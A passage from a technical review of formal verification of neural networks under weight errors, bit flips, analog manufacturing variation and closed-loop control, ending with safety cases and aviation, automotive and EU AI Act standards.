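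If a later layer's weights also vary, their errors multiply those from earlier layers. ModelStar replaces all these products with one independent range per neuron, which is sound but loose.

The main tests used a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. In the NNV3 evaluation, Tumlin and colleagues varied every weight of the fourth layer by up to 0.2% of the layer's range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits. ModelStar proved the classification of 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an older method called Certificated-Robust. Images without a proof remain unresolved. Zubair and colleagues found a similar gap between the methods when they varied the 802,816 weights of the first layer. With a variation of 0.03%, ModelStar proved the classification of 189 of 200 images, compared with 52 for the older method. They wrote their own version of the older method because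 its code was not available.

Most of these results vary one layer at a time, while rounding changes all the layers at once. In the example network with d = 0.25, y stays at or above 0.25 if only the hidden layer varies and at or above 0.5 if only the output layer varies, but it can fall to −0.25 if both vary. Proving each layer robust separately therefore does not prove that a quantised network is robust.

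Zubair and colleagues also varied two layers together. At some error sizes in the third and fourth layers, ModelStar verified all 200 images, while the older method verified none. But these tests used errors of at most 0.03% of the third layer's range, far below the 0.2% that 8-bit rounding can cause.

Running time limits the method to a few narrow layers. The software may solve linear programs for every neuron in the ReLU layers after the one with uncertain weights, and each linear program grows with the number of variables. VeriVITAL suggests concentrating on the later, smaller layers or on selected weights. This suits a fault confined to one part of the memory, but not rounding. ModelStar currently handles fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers, one input at a time. It does not model devices that calculate in integers, which also round every intermediate result.

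A proof that the whole network tolerates weight errors up to a given size seems most useful for hardware where engineers can limit the errors but not predict them. For example, some analog chips store weights in memristors, components with a programmable resistance, and the programming circuit writes each value repeatedly until it is close enough to the target. Designers could use the proof to decide how much error to allow.

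### Flipped bits

A memory fault changes few weights but can change them a lot. Radiation, a failing memory cell or an attacker can flip a bit. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, flipping bits there. The program doesn't need access to the network's own data.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on the number format. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight in the layer. Quantisation therefore offers some protection, but it can still leave the network vulnerable. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give the example of a stored weight of 85 that becomes −43 when its sign bit flips.

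The example network is small enough to check every flip. Its nine parameters, including the biases, take up 72 bits if each has 8. At (1, 0.5), four single flips violate the requirement:

- the sign bit of the first neuron's weight on x1
- the sign bit of the first output weight
- the sign bit of the first neuron's bias
- the sign bit of the output bias

For instance, when the first output weight drops from 127 steps to −1, y falls from 1 to about −0.51. If the sensors may also err by up to 0.3, three more bits become critical, bringing the total to seven of 72. These three are the second-highest bits of the two weights listed above and of the second neuron's bias. Engineers could store critical bits twice or put them in error-correcting memory.

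Checking every bit flip separately takes too long for larger networks. A collision avoidance network with 13,000 8-bit parameters has 104,000 bits, each needing its own verification run. BFAVerifier, the program by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, instead replaces a parameter with an interval that contains its original value and all its flipped values. The eight flips of 127 give −1, 63, 95, 111, 119, 123, 125 and 126, so the interval runs from −1 to 127. The program then bounds the output using linear bound propagation, extended to uncertain parameters.

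Such wide intervals make the bounds loose, and most of the values in them cannot result from a bit flip. BFAVerifier therefore cuts the interval into smaller pieces and can use a binary search to choose them. If this also fails, it encodes the problem as an exact mixed-integer linear program and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi.

An exact formulation is possible because a flipped weight has only a few possible values. In the example, one can write the first output weight as

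w = (127 − 128·b8 − 64·b7 − … − b1)/127

where each b is 0 or 1 and at most one of them is 1. The product of b and a signal h between 0 and U can be replaced with a new variable p and four linear conditions:

- p ≥ 0 and p ≤ U·b
- p ≤ h and p ≥ h − U·(1 − b)

These conditions force p to be 0 if b is 0 and to equal h if b is 1. No similar method is exact for a weight that can take any value in an interval.

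Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested BFAVerifier on digit classifiers and collision avoidance networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4 to 8 bits per parameter, allowing attacks that flip one to four bits. Its interval analysis was up to 30 times faster than checking each flip separately with a standard bound, and it proved a similar number of cases, including some that the separate checks could not prove. The exact program settled many of the remaining cases. For most of the networks, BFAVerifier could prove that no allowed attack succeeds.

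By default, BFAVerifier covers attacks that change a single parameter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that current attack tools typically flip only one bit and that flipping several chosen bits is slow and unlikely to succeed. This assumption is reasonable for Rowhammer, but faults can accumulate in a device that is never restarted. The proof should then cover as many flips as can occur before the device next reloads its weights. BFAVerifier also assumes that the device calculates in floating point after reading the stored integers, so it does not cover integer arithmetic.

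### Analog circuits

An analog neural network computes with electric currents, which saves energy, but its weights depend on the physical properties of the transistors. In May 2026, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues presented a way to analyse how manufacturing variation affects such a circuit. Designers usually simulate the circuit many times with randomly varied transistors, and must repeat this for every new network.

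Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues' circuit stores each weight in 6 bits, which gives 64 possible settings. More than 50 transistor parameters can vary, but a variance-based sensitivity analysis of a single neuron found that two of them, both affecting the threshold voltage, explain most of the variation. For each setting, the researchers fitted a cubic polynomial that gives the actual weight as a function of these two parameters, and added a small error term for the rest. This takes 12 minutes and works for every network built from the same neuron.

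The same two parameters affect all the weights, so the errors are strongly correlated. Ordinary zonotopes cannot represent the curved relationship, and in one test their enclosure was too large to prove the answer. Polynomial zonotopes keep products and powers of the error terms, and they proved the answer in the same test.

For a small convolutional digit classifier, simulating 1,000 varied circuits on a single input image took 84,409 seconds (more than 23 hours), while the new analysis took 3.37 seconds. Much of this speedup must come from replacing the transistor simulation with a polynomial. Randomly sampling the polynomial model would also be fast but would not give an enclosure.

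The next table gives the share of test inputs that the ideal network classifies correctly, and the share proven correct when the two parameters may vary by one, two or three standard deviations (σ).

| Network | Ideal | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| Digits, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
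| Digits, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

A value of 28% means that the method could prove, for 28% of the images, that every circuit in the range classifies them correctly. A given manufactured circuit may classify more than 28% correctly, because different circuits may fail on different images and some of the missing proofs may be due to loose enclosures. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues expect convolutional networks to be less sensitive because they have fewer weights, yet the convolutional classifier has the lower verified accuracy at 2σ and 3σ. The table does not show whether this is due to the circuit or the enclosure.

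They also conclude that about 95% of the circuits could be used in production, since accuracy at 2σ remains competitive. This is plausible for the breast cancer network, but the convolutional classifier loses 29 points of accuracy at 2σ. The 95% is also too high if the two parameters vary independently, because both are then within 2σ on only about 91% of the circuits.

The proof is valid for the polynomial model, so none of these figures is a worst-case proof for the physical circuit. The simulations are statistical evidence that the model resembles the circuit. At 3σ, the computed sets enclosed 99.51% of the simulated outputs for the convolutional classifier and 97.77% for the fully connected digit classifier. Some misses are expected because normally distributed parameters sometimes exceed three standard deviations. For the digit classifier, however, about 99.5% of the circuits should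 have both parameters in range, so the polynomial model probably omits some of the real variation. The analysis does not yet include differences between neighbouring transistors on one chip or electrical noise.

### What the complexity results say

Two results from 2026 show why an exact, fast method for uncertain weights is unlikely to appear. One concerns weights that are known but noisy, and the other concerns weights that are unknown.

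The July paper *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* proves that some hard cases stay hard when a little random noise changes the network's weights. The proof turns a logic puzzle with m clauses into a network whose largest output is one third of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together. It uses puzzles in which either all clauses can be satisfied or at least a tenth always fail, because telling these two cases apart is already NP-hard. The largest output is then either m/3 or at most 0.3m.

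Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every parameter. A limit halfway between the two cases leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on either side. The combined effect of the noise is at most about 0.009m on average, and the chance that it exceeds the margin shrinks exponentially as m grows, so the noisy network almost always gives the same answer as the original. A method that verified every noisy network quickly would therefore also solve these NP-hard puzzles quickly. The result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

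In September, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* examined the case in which the weights are known only to lie within given limits. Deciding whether some allowed setting of the weights leads to a violation is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists generally believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, partly because a solution may consist of irrational numbers that cannot be written down exactly and checked.

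The proof starts from a problem with only two kinds of equation, a + b = c and a·b = 1, where every unknown lies in a short interval. The weights of a network can represent the unknowns. A signal of 1 that passes through two weights in a row becomes their product, and a neuron can add two signals. The outputs can then take the required values exactly when the equations have a solution.

The construction needs no ReLUs. A network without ReLUs is easy to verify when its weights are known, so the difficulty comes entirely from multiplying unknowns. The difficulty remains even if each weight can vary only slightly, so tighter manufacturing tolerances do not make every case easy.

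Solvers that combine linear arithmetic with choices between cases therefore cannot answer this question exactly in general. A program can instead bound the products, as ModelStar does, or use polynomial arithmetic, which takes much longer. The result does not apply to a single flipped bit in a quantised network, because each flip gives a known network that ordinary methods can check.

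## Following disturbances through the control loop

A controller's output changes the state of the physical system, which determines the next sensor reading, so an error in one reading affects all later ones. Feedback can shrink or enlarge the error at each step, and analyzing the network alone is not enough to determine which.

The example network controls nothing, so a simpler system has to illustrate this. Its state x should stay near 0 and changes at every step according to

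next x = a·x + u

The parameter a belongs to the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. The value of a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, for example because the load varies. The controller is a network that reads x with a sensor error s of up to 0.1 and returns u = −0.5·(x + s).

Suppose a designer makes this network ten times less sensitive, so that it returns u = −0.05·(x + s). A sensor error now changes the output by at most 0.005, so the network is very robust. But if a is 1.1, x grows by 5% at every step and doubles within 15 steps.

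A fragile network can also be part of a safe system. Suppose the original network has a defect that makes it return 0.3 instead of about −0.05 when the reading is close to 0.1. The network fails a local robustness test there. In the loop, x jumps to about 0.41, then falls to at most 0.30 and 0.23 over the next two steps. If the system tolerates any x up to 1, the defect does no harm, even if it recurs.

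### One step of the analysis

Closed-loop reachability computes the reachable set after every step, which here means all the states the system could be in. Each step works as follows:

1. Start with a set of possible states.
2. Add the sensor errors to get every reading the network could receive.
3. Bound the network's output over these readings with the methods for single networks.
4. Apply the plant equation to the states, outputs and plant parameters.
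5. Enclose the result in a set with a simple shape, check it against the requirement and repeat.

If the plant moves continuously, the program also has to enclose its path between two controller updates.

For the one-state system, substituting u into the plant equation gives

next x = (a − 0.5)·x − 0.5·s, so |next x| ≤ 0.6·|x| + 0.05

If x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, its largest possible size falls to 0.65, 0.44 and 0.314, and settles at 0.125.

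A program that passes on only the range of u gets a very different answer. It knows that |u| is at most 0.5·|x| + 0.05 but not which u belongs to which x, so it has to add the two ranges:

|next x| ≤ 1.1·|x| + 0.5·|x| + 0.05 = 1.6·|x| + 0.05

This bound grows without limit. It combines x = 1 with u = 0.55, although the controller returns 0.55 only when x is −1.

Linear bounds preserve most of the dependence between x and u. A ReLU network can compute the controller with two hidden neurons, as −0.5·max(0, z) + 0.5·max(0, −z), where z = x + s. Both neurons are unstable, and the linear relaxation with the best slopes gives a bound of 0.6·|x| + 0.1. Splitting at z = 0 restores the exact bound.

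| Step | Exact link | Linear relaxation | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.412 | 4.35 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.255 | 119 |
| Final value | 0.125 | 0.25 | none |

Cutting the starting set into small cells delays the growth but does not stop it. For a cell from 0.9 to 1, the method without the link gives upper limits of 0.70, 0.69, 0.89 and 1.32.

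The same effect appears in real programs. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) computes the starting states from which a small rover might hit an obstacle. An older version of NNV, which encloses the states in a box after every step, gave a set 1.9 times as large as the one from the paper's own method for half a second of driving, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) address the problem by applying branch and bound to the plant and the network together, which preserves the links across time steps. They still consider scalability the central obstacle.

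Plant parameters need the same care as sensor bias. A vehicle's mass stays constant during a run, while a gust of wind changes from moment to moment. The analyst can represent a constant parameter as an added state component that never changes. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a braking car whose brake gain lies between 8 and 10. In general, a proof for a constant disturbance does not cover one that varies, although the distinction makes no difference in the one-state system because the worst case has a = 1.1 at every step.

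### What programs could verify in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of the annual competition for neural-network control. Four programs attempted twelve benchmark systems on the same server. The next table shows the times of three of them on selected tasks. "Smaller start" means the program succeeded only for a reduced set of starting states.

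| System and task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, keep a safe distance | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple car model, reach a target | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Rigid body, avoid certain rotations | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor, hold its altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller start |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
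| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Airplane, stay within limits | violated | violated | violated |
| Cart with balancing pole | smaller start | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking, speed limit | unknown | no result | smaller start |

Robust training made the navigation controller 180 times faster to verify with CORA, but it does not guarantee a safe control loop. For the double pendulum, all three programs found a violation for the controller labelled "more robust", while two of them verified the "less robust" one. The "more robust" controller had to meet tighter limits, however, so the comparison is not quite fair.

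No program verified the balancing pole for the full starting set. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 passes through the loop, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this frequency makes the bounds loose. CORA verified a smaller starting set, with each of the four ranges reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

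The docking task also remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit, and the small margin probably contributes too. In the worst starting state, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so even a slightly loose enclosure exceeds the limit immediately. JuliaReach succeeded when the starting speeds were halved.

The fourth program, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, but the benchmarks specify updates at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, the other three programs verified the requirement, while immrax found a violation. A proof therefore depends on the assumed timing of the controller.

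Whether a control loop is safe can also depend on how people behave. In a collision avoidance benchmark, the network advises a pilot, who may respond with different accelerations. With the aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation for one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. The original requirement covers every combination of choices, so even a proof for the second pilot would not show that the system meets it.

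These networks have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than many that programs can verify in isolation. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, in which five programs worked on the same benchmarks. The verdicts of the four that returned have hardly changed since then, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some tasks.

### Certificates for unlimited time

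Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed number of steps, but a certificate can cover unlimited time because it proves a property of a single step that then applies to every later step.

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B is at most 0 at every starting state.
- B is positive at every forbidden state.
- No step can take B from 0 or below to a positive value.

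Together, these properties mean that the system never reaches a forbidden state. Suppose the one-state system may start with x anywhere between −1 and 1 and must keep x in that range. Then B = |x| − 1 works, because if |x| ≤ 1, the next |x| is at most 0.65.

The same calculation shows that the certificate holds for any a from 0.9 to 1.45 when sensor errors are at most 0.1, and for sensor errors of up to 0.8 when a is between 0.9 and 1.1.

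A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that is never negative and decreases at every step until the state is close to the target. Finding one proves that the system approaches its target. For the one-state system, V = |x| works because the next V is at most 0.6·V + 0.05, which is smaller than V whenever V is above 0.125. The state therefore approaches the range from −0.125 to 0.125 and cannot leave it once inside.

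Such a function is harder to find for a larger system. One approach is to fit a polynomial or a second neural network to simulated runs, then use a verification program to search for a state that breaks one of the conditions. Each counterexample is used to refit the function. The program has to check only one step, but it must check it across the whole region where B is at most 0, which can be much larger than the sets in a reachability analysis.

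If the controller acts on an estimated state, the certificate must allow for the estimation error. Lin and colleagues note that such a certificate may not exist if the error bound is too large. In the one-state system, no certificate exists when sensor errors can exceed 0.8, and the state can then leave its limits. For a complicated system, a failed search may only mean that the analyst tried the wrong type of function.

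### Cameras: bounding the perception error

No simple equation gives the image a camera will record in a particular state. One way around this is to bound the error of the network that interprets the image, without modeling the image itself. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues calculate how far a disturbance of the image can move the estimated state, then use that bound in a reachability analysis. They assume the network is perfectly accurate on undisturbed images. For safety over unlimited time, the bound must be global, covering every possible image.

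Lin and colleagues study a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft. The network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula with two gains turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. The researchers measure the network's errors on simulated runway images and choose error limits that cover a stated share of them.

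Their method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the end of the run. At every point of a grid of states, it computes the smallest distance to the runway edge that the aircraft could still reach:

V(state, now) = the smaller of the present distance and the lowest V(next state, later) over all allowed errors

If V is positive at the start, no sequence of allowed errors can take the aircraft off the runway. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. The grid had 101 points for each of three state variables, about a million in total. A quadrotor with twelve state variables would need about 10^24 points, so the plain grid method suits only small systems.

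Lin and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway if the limits cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% the same controller was unsafe, but they found other gains that were safe. If the gain on the distance is too high, the aircraft overcorrects when its position estimate is wrong, and if the gain on the heading is too high, it can drift off while it appears aligned.

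The 99.68% figure is not a probability of safety. If the camera took one image a second and the errors were independent, at least 6% of the 20-second runs would contain an error outside the limits. Most of these runs would probably still be safe, because the system can usually correct one bad estimate, but the proof does not cover them. The proof is conservative in another respect, because it allows for the worst error within the limits at every moment, which is more severe than ordinary noise.

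Aviation systems also compute error bounds during operation. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) defines a protection level as an upper bound on the error in the aircraft's estimated position and orientation. The bound holds with a specified probability, even if a fault has gone undetected. The system compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that is still safe.

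### Cameras: modelling the image

The alternative is to replace the camera in the loop with a second network trained to produce an image for each state. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which add random numbers to the state to make their images vary. Those numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which conditions a given range of them covers.

Geng and colleagues remove the random numbers, so their model produces exactly one image per state. They also train the model so that the controller responds to its image as it does to the real one. In four simulated control tasks, the resulting bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, partly because a single image per state leaves out changes in light and weather. The model may also need retraining whenever the controller changes.

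Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the variation but tie it to a few physical quantities such as lighting. They tested their verification procedure on an emergency braking system in which a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images. They divided the starting states (distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells.

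| Image model | Method | Verified | Violated | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | new | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, physical quantities | new | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all the unresolved cells in the last row are ones the program had not yet reached. On the greyscale version, 3,774 of the proofs needed a backward analysis, which starts from the collision and shows that the states the car can be in partway through the run cannot lead to it.

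Most of the violations have little to do with the network. In this model, the car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v. By that formula, no controller could prevent a collision from about 32% of the starting states, and 35% of the cells are violated. A cell counts as violated even if only part of it is unsafe.

The complete result also depends on the less realistic images. The greyscale GAN scored 0.45 for similarity to held-out images, where 1 is a perfect match, and the new colour model scored 0.82. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original perception network with a simpler one. In about ten GPU-hours they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with a network of the original type and size, although that network estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

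### Searching for failures by simulation

As with single networks, verifiers search for failures before attempting a proof. Akinwande and colleagues simulate many random starting states and image conditions for each cell and recheck every collision in more precise arithmetic. In their experiments, plain random sampling found most of the failures. CORA also simulates first, then confirms any violation with a reachability analysis, because the simulation contains numerical errors.

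Random sampling can miss failures that require a particular sequence of errors. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover driving in the dark, with 10,000 runs from each state of a grid. The estimates had stabilised after a tenth of the runs, yet the simulations missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation found. Methods for sampling rare events can help, with each whole run treated as one sample.

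### When the model is wrong

A closed-loop proof is valid for the real system only if the model includes everything the plant and sensors can do. If a is really 1.3 in the one-state system, x can settle at 0.25, twice the proven limit. If a is 1.6, x can grow indefinitely.

An analyst can allow for some mismatch by adding it to the disturbances. If the real next state can differ from the predicted one by up to w, the final bound in the example becomes (0.05 + w)/0.4. A mismatch of 0.02 at each step raises this bound from 0.125 to 0.175.

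A proof requires an upper limit on the mismatch between the image model and the camera, which is hard to obtain. Geng and colleagues report that their image model changes the braking command by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 20 test runs, the simulated states differed from the real ones by an average of 4.5% of their range. Both figures are averages, but a proof would need the maximum or at least a confidence bound. Akinwande and colleagues trained their image model on simulated images and acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that it matches the camera.

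A monitor can also check the model during operation. Suppose the one-state system reads 0.5. The true state is then between 0.4 and 0.6, and the controller returns −0.25. If the model is correct, the next reading must lie between 0.01 and 0.51, so a reading of 0.6 would prove it wrong. But if a is 1.3 and both readings happen to be accurate, the next reading is 0.4, and the monitor raises no alarm because 0.4 is within the predicted range.

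## Assembling the safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a system that contains a neural network, the argument links a hazard to a requirement on the network, then to the disturbances the network will encounter and the evidence that it withstands them. Somebody has to reduce or accept any risk that the evidence does not rule out.

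Suppose the output y of the example network sets the flow of coolant to a machine, and the flow stops at y = 0. The case could look like this:

| Step | Claim | Support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The coolant stops and the machine overheats | Hazard analysis of the whole plant | The pump can fail too |
| Requirement | y > 0 at every reading | The flow stops only at y ≤ 0 | A very small flow may not cool enough |
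| Perturbation set | Each sensor errs by up to 0.3 | Data sheet limits for bias, drift and noise | Late recalibration |
| Evidence | y is at least 0.4 around (1, 0.5) | Linear bounds with one split | Covers one reading |
| Parameters | The device uses the analysed weights | Rounding to 8 bits leaves them unchanged | A memory fault can change them |
| Remaining risk | The second sensor can drop to 0 | A detector outside the network | The detector needs its own evidence |

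Writing down the weak points often produces useful numbers. Bias and noise together take up 0.18 of the robustness radius of 0.5, which leaves 0.32 for drift. At 0.01 a month, drift can continue for just under 32 months before a violation becomes possible at (1, 0.5), so the safety case can include a recalibration deadline for the operator.

The evidence also has to cover more than one reading. With errors of up to 0.3 in each sensor, the requirement holds for 83.9% of the operating domain by area. In the other 16.1%, where the second true value or both values are low, some errors within this limit cause a violation. If the plant keeps both true values above 0.3, the requirement always holds for these errors, but the safety argument then also needs evidence that the plant keeps them there.

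### Adding up the evidence by region

An operational profile lists the conditions in which the system will work and the share of operation that each of them takes up. With a profile, the analyst can combine different kinds of evidence. The overall failure probability is the sum, over all regions, of each region's share times the failure probability within it. Suppose a system responds to separate demands, such as landings:

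| Region | Share of demands | Bound on failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven safe | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled | 9% | 10^−5 | 9 × 10^−7 |
| Unanalysed, counted as failing | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.0100009, or about one failure in a hundred demands, and almost all of it comes from the unanalysed 1%. Establishing the bound for the sampled region takes about 300,000 runs without a violation. Ten times as many runs would lower the total by less than 0.01%, while proving half of the unanalysed 1% safe would roughly halve it.

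Counting every unanalysed demand as a failure is pessimistic, because the network probably handles most of them correctly. But using a lower figure requires evidence.

The zero in the first row depends on the proof's assumptions. Suppose each demand uses one reading and the perturbation set covers sensor noise only up to four standard deviations. About 6 readings in 100,000 then fall outside the set, so the proven region could contribute up to 5.7 × 10^−5, about 60 times as much as the sampled region. A bug in the verification program would add to this.

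The shares are also estimates. If 100 of 10,000 independently recorded demands fell into the unanalysed region, the 95% upper limit on that region's share is about 1.2%. A total that combines this limit with a 95% bound from sampling holds with only 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong.

For a network with a few inputs, a program can prove a property over whole ranges of readings, and the profile gives the share of operation in those ranges. For camera images, however, proofs cover only tiny neighbourhoods around test images, so the 90% in the first row would itself be a statistical estimate.

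A profile can also go out of date. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft international standard on statistical methods, treats a change in proportions as a robustness concern in its own right (ISO, 2025). Its example is a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women and then used where 80% of the speakers are men. If the unanalysed 1% above is heavy rain, and its share triples in a wet season, the failure bound also triples, although the network is the same.

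### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Regulators require failures that could destroy a large aircraft to be extremely improbable, which usually means a rate of about 10^−9 per flight hour. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why testing cannot demonstrate such a low rate.

Under the zero-failure rule, supporting the claim requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An analyst who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure can give only even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini judged other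 evidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar systems, too weak to make up for such a large shortfall in testing.

A thousand computers, each simulating operation a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the simulator would have to accurately model events that are almost as rare as failures at the target rate. If it leaves out a sensor fault that occurs once in 10 million hours and always causes a failure, the true failure rate is at least a hundred times the target.

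Testing can demonstrate less demanding failure rates. A rate of 10^−5 per hour, which aircraft rules associate with major but survivable failures, requires 300,000 hours of testing, and a hundred test rigs could complete them in four months.

The limit applies only to evidence from observed operation, so a proof can in principle support a much lower failure rate. In practice, the proof's assumptions about the sensors and the plant also come from limited observations. An engineer who has measured a sensor for 10,000 hours has little basis for bounding its error over a billion hours.

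### What the standards ask for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with neural-network robustness directly. According to part 2, which ISO published in 2023, statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. The standard covers four properties:

- stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change
- sensitivity, the extent to which it varies
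- relevance, the ranking of the inputs by their influence on the output
- reachability, whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed it as a Draft International Standard on which voting had closed. The draft requires much of what a safety case needs. Developers must define and justify thresholds. If they break results down by region, they must also justify the breakdown, so that it does not skew the evaluation. They must test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. After deployment, they must regularly collect data that represent actual use and check them against the original thresholds, at a frequency that depends on the risk.

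Under the draft, developers should also use statistical methods to check whether a change of arithmetic on the device breaks a threshold. These checks would catch ordinary rounding problems, but probably not a network that someone has altered to fail at a particular precision on a few chosen inputs.

In aviation, an early step was *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace. It applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical parts, as does Collins's competition benchmark. The project checked properties such as stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity here means that worse signs of wear must not lengthen the predicted life.

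In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a new draft of its guidance paper on AI, which now also covers reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a person present.

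In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. It suggests that AI-based tools may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks their outputs. The same reasoning would favour verification programs that produce a checkable proof. However, EASA's guidance sets objectives, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods meet them. An applicant therefore has to persuade the regulator that a conformal set, for example, is acceptable evidence.

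Industry is preparing its own process standard, numbered ARP6983 by the engineering society SAE and ED-324 by the European standards body EUROCAE. According to a presentation of its seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation. Developers cannot use the standard if the initial hazard assessment assigns the function a development assurance level above C. Level C is for functions whose failure would have major effects, so the functions with a target of 10^−9 per hour are excluded. The draft drew about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot. The standard missed its planned publication date of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 as the target.

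The presentation treats a deployed network as ordinary software, which is either correct or incorrect, but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted errors. These views are hard to reconcile because conventional aviation software has no accepted error rate. An assessor will need to know whether a single counterexample is a defect that the developer must fix or part of an error rate that the system can tolerate.

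For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a flipped bit in memory. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera network fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system and support them with an assurance argument that they maintain after the vehicle is on the road. In a robustness analysis, parameter variation provides evidence about the hazards covered by ISO 26262, and input variation mostly provides evidence about those covered by ISO 21448.

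The EU's AI Act is much less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. As *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes, these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act covers aircraft and road vehicles indirectly, by requiring later rules for these sectors to take its requirements into account. EASA made its proposal for aviation in response.

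The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a change to the law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the leasing federation Leaseurope (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

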